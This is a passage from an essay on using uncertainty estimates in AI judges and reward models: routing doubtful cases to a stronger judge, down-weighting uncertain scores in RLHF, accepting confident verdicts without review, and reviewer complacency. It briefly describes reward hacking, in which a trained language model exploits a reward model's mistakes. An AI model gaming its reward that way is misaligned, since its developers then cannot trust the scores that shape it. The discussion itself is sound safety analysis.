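Coherence tests check for conflicts among one judge's verdicts. Damani and colleagues did this by adding up a model's confidence in rival answers. Suppose a judge prefers the plain poem to the ornate one, the ornate one to a rhymed one, and the rhymed one to the plain one, each with 90% confidence. If the poems can be ranked from best to worst, at most two of these verdicts can be right, so the three confidence numbers should add up to no more than 200%. They add up to 270%, so they are at least 23 points too high on average.

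This conclusion holds for both poems and proofs, but a judge that always undervalues strangers can pass every coherence test. Using coherence as a sign of accuracy requires evidence that coherent judges are right more often, which again can only be checked against known answers.

The other two methods have the same limitation. Researchers validated the surprisingly popular answer on questions about capitals and skin lesions, and reciprocal scoring on questions about oil prices, because they could check the answers. Trusting either method on questions about promises is another case of extrapolative calibration, and needs its own explanation of why the method should still work there.

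### Sending uncertain cases to a better judge

The least demanding use of uncertainty is to pass uncertain cases to a person or a stronger judge. This works even if the confidence numbers are far too high or too low, as long as the judgments passed on are wrong more often than the rest.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this with a small, fast reward model and DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model. The reward model's uncertainty was higher for pairs of answers further from its training data, and the team sent pairs above an uncertainty threshold to DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also tried sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to catch models that prefer style to substance.

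| Subject | Reward model alone | 44% of pairs sent at random | 44% sent by uncertainty | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.5 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 95.7 |
| Code | 54.2 | 69.9 | 78.3 | 87.8 |
| Chat | 67.1 | 70.1 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| Average | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty did better than choosing at random in all four subjects. The advantage was larger in mathematics and code than in chat, but DeepSeek-R1's lead over the reward model, which limits how much sending it a pair can help, was also larger there. Comparison is also hard because all the subjects shared one threshold, so the share of pairs sent may have differed between them. This might explain an exception on RewardBench, where sending 42.5% of pairs by uncertainty gave 90.0% accuracy on safety questions and sending them at random gave 91.6%. If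 the reward model was confident about most safety questions, few of them would have gone to DeepSeek-R1.

If ranking cases by uncertainty worked no better than chance, this method would do about as well as sending cases to the second judge at random, which still helps when that judge is better. It would do worse than random selection only if the ranking were worse than chance, so it is the safest of these uses to try on a new subject.

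For value judgments, it is hard to find a better judge. Nobody can show that DeepSeek-R1 is better than a small reward model at weighing promises, and if both give too little weight to strangers' interests, passing the case from one to the other won't correct the error. Xu and colleagues also send cases to the stronger judge only when the uncertainty comes from a lack of training data (epistemic uncertainty), because a stronger judge can't remove real disagreement among people.

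### Giving uncertain scores less weight in training

A more demanding use is to let uncertainty control how much a language model learns from each score. Developers often have the language model write several answers to a prompt and then train it towards those that score above the group's average. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to prevent this with a method called UARM. Their reward model gives each answer a score and an interval meant to contain its actual rating 90% of the time. The answer's influence on training is then multiplied by

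weight = S / (S + N)

where S is an estimate of how much the answers' true quality varies, and N is larger when the interval is wider. If S is 4, an answer with N = 1 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with N = 16 gets 0.2.

Unlike the decision to pass a case on, this formula uses the size of the uncertainty as well as its rank. If every interval were twice as wide and S stayed at 4, N would be four times as large and the weights would fall to 0.5 and 0.06. The order of the answers would be the same, but the first would have more than eight times the influence of the second, up from four. A developer therefore needs intervals of about the right width on the kind of answer being scored.

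In an example from the paper, a good short answer scores 8 and a padded, repetitive one scores 20, which raises the group's average to 9. Ordinary training would push the model strongly towards the padded answer and slightly away from the good one. UARM gives the padded answer a wide interval and hardly any influence. But the formula still compares every score with the distorted average of 9, so training pushes the model away from the good answer.

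On three sets of rated answers, UARM's uncertainty estimates identified answers that it scored more accurately. On UltraFeedback, where a language model had supplied the ratings, the average squared error was 0.38 for the half of the answers UARM was most confident about, compared with 1.48 for a random half scored by a model without uncertainty estimates. These results show that UARM can usefully rank answers by confidence on the kind of data it was trained on. The abstract also claims that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments test only the reward model's predictions, not a language model trained with them.

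Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable if training leads the language model to write very different answers. Errors with narrow intervals are a bigger problem. If the reward model overrates ornate poems and gives them narrow intervals, those poems keep nearly their full weight while answers with wide intervals lose theirs, so the error's share of the influence on training grows.

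### Acting on confident verdicts without review

The most demanding use is to act on confident verdicts that no one has checked. This requires errors to be rare when uncertainty is low.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 verdicts, and its operator accepts the 600 given with at least 90% confidence. People review the other 400, half of which are wrong. On checkable tasks, 90% of the accepted verdicts were right. On a new subject, that share might still be 90%, or only 65%.

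| | 90% of accepted verdicts right | 65% of accepted verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts among the 600 accepted | 60 | 210 |
| Wrong verdicts among the 400 reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong verdicts in a random 400, for comparison | 104 | 164 |
| AUROC of accepted versus reviewed | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Even when accuracy above the threshold is 65%, the threshold helps direct review. The 400 verdicts below it contain 200 errors, while 400 chosen at random would contain about 164. This is the weak discrimination that the transfer argument requires. But an operator who acts on the other 600 verdicts makes 210 mistakes, instead of the 60 expected at 90% accuracy. If a right decision gains one unit and a wrong one loses five, the accepted verdicts produce a net gain of 240 units at 90% accuracy and a net loss of 660 at 65%. The operator breaks even at about 83%.

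Weak transfer can therefore justify the first use and still make the last one disastrous. In medicine, an operator can find out which column applies by having doctors check 50 accepted verdicts. About 45 should be right if the first column applies, and 32 or 33 if the second does. For advice about promises, no such count is possible, and the system could behave the same way whichever column applies.

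### When reviewers relax

Using uncertainty to direct review can do more harm than wasting some effort, because flagging some verdicts changes how people treat the others. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers who have to get through a large volume of AI work quickly may catch fewer of its mistakes. A system that marks certain cases as doubtful gives them a reason to hurry through the rest.

Suppose reviewers with no flags read all 1,000 verdicts and catch half of the errors. With flags, they read the 400 doubtful verdicts closely and catch 80% of the errors there, but they skim the 600 confident ones and catch only 10%. Suppose also that half of the doubtful verdicts are wrong. If 90% of the confident verdicts are right, the flags raise the number of errors caught from 130 to 166. If only 65% are right, the flags lower it from 205 to 181, even though the flagged verdicts are still wrong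 more often than the others.

A partial remedy is to mix some unflagged verdicts in with the flagged ones that reviewers read closely, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the verdicts can be checked, this also shows how often the confident ones are wrong. For verdicts about promises, it can keep reviewers attentive, but their corrections are further value judgments.

The woman asking about her promise has no review team. If the system has warned her several times that it was unsure, she may assume that this answer is safe because it has no warning, and call her friend to cancel without thinking it through herself.
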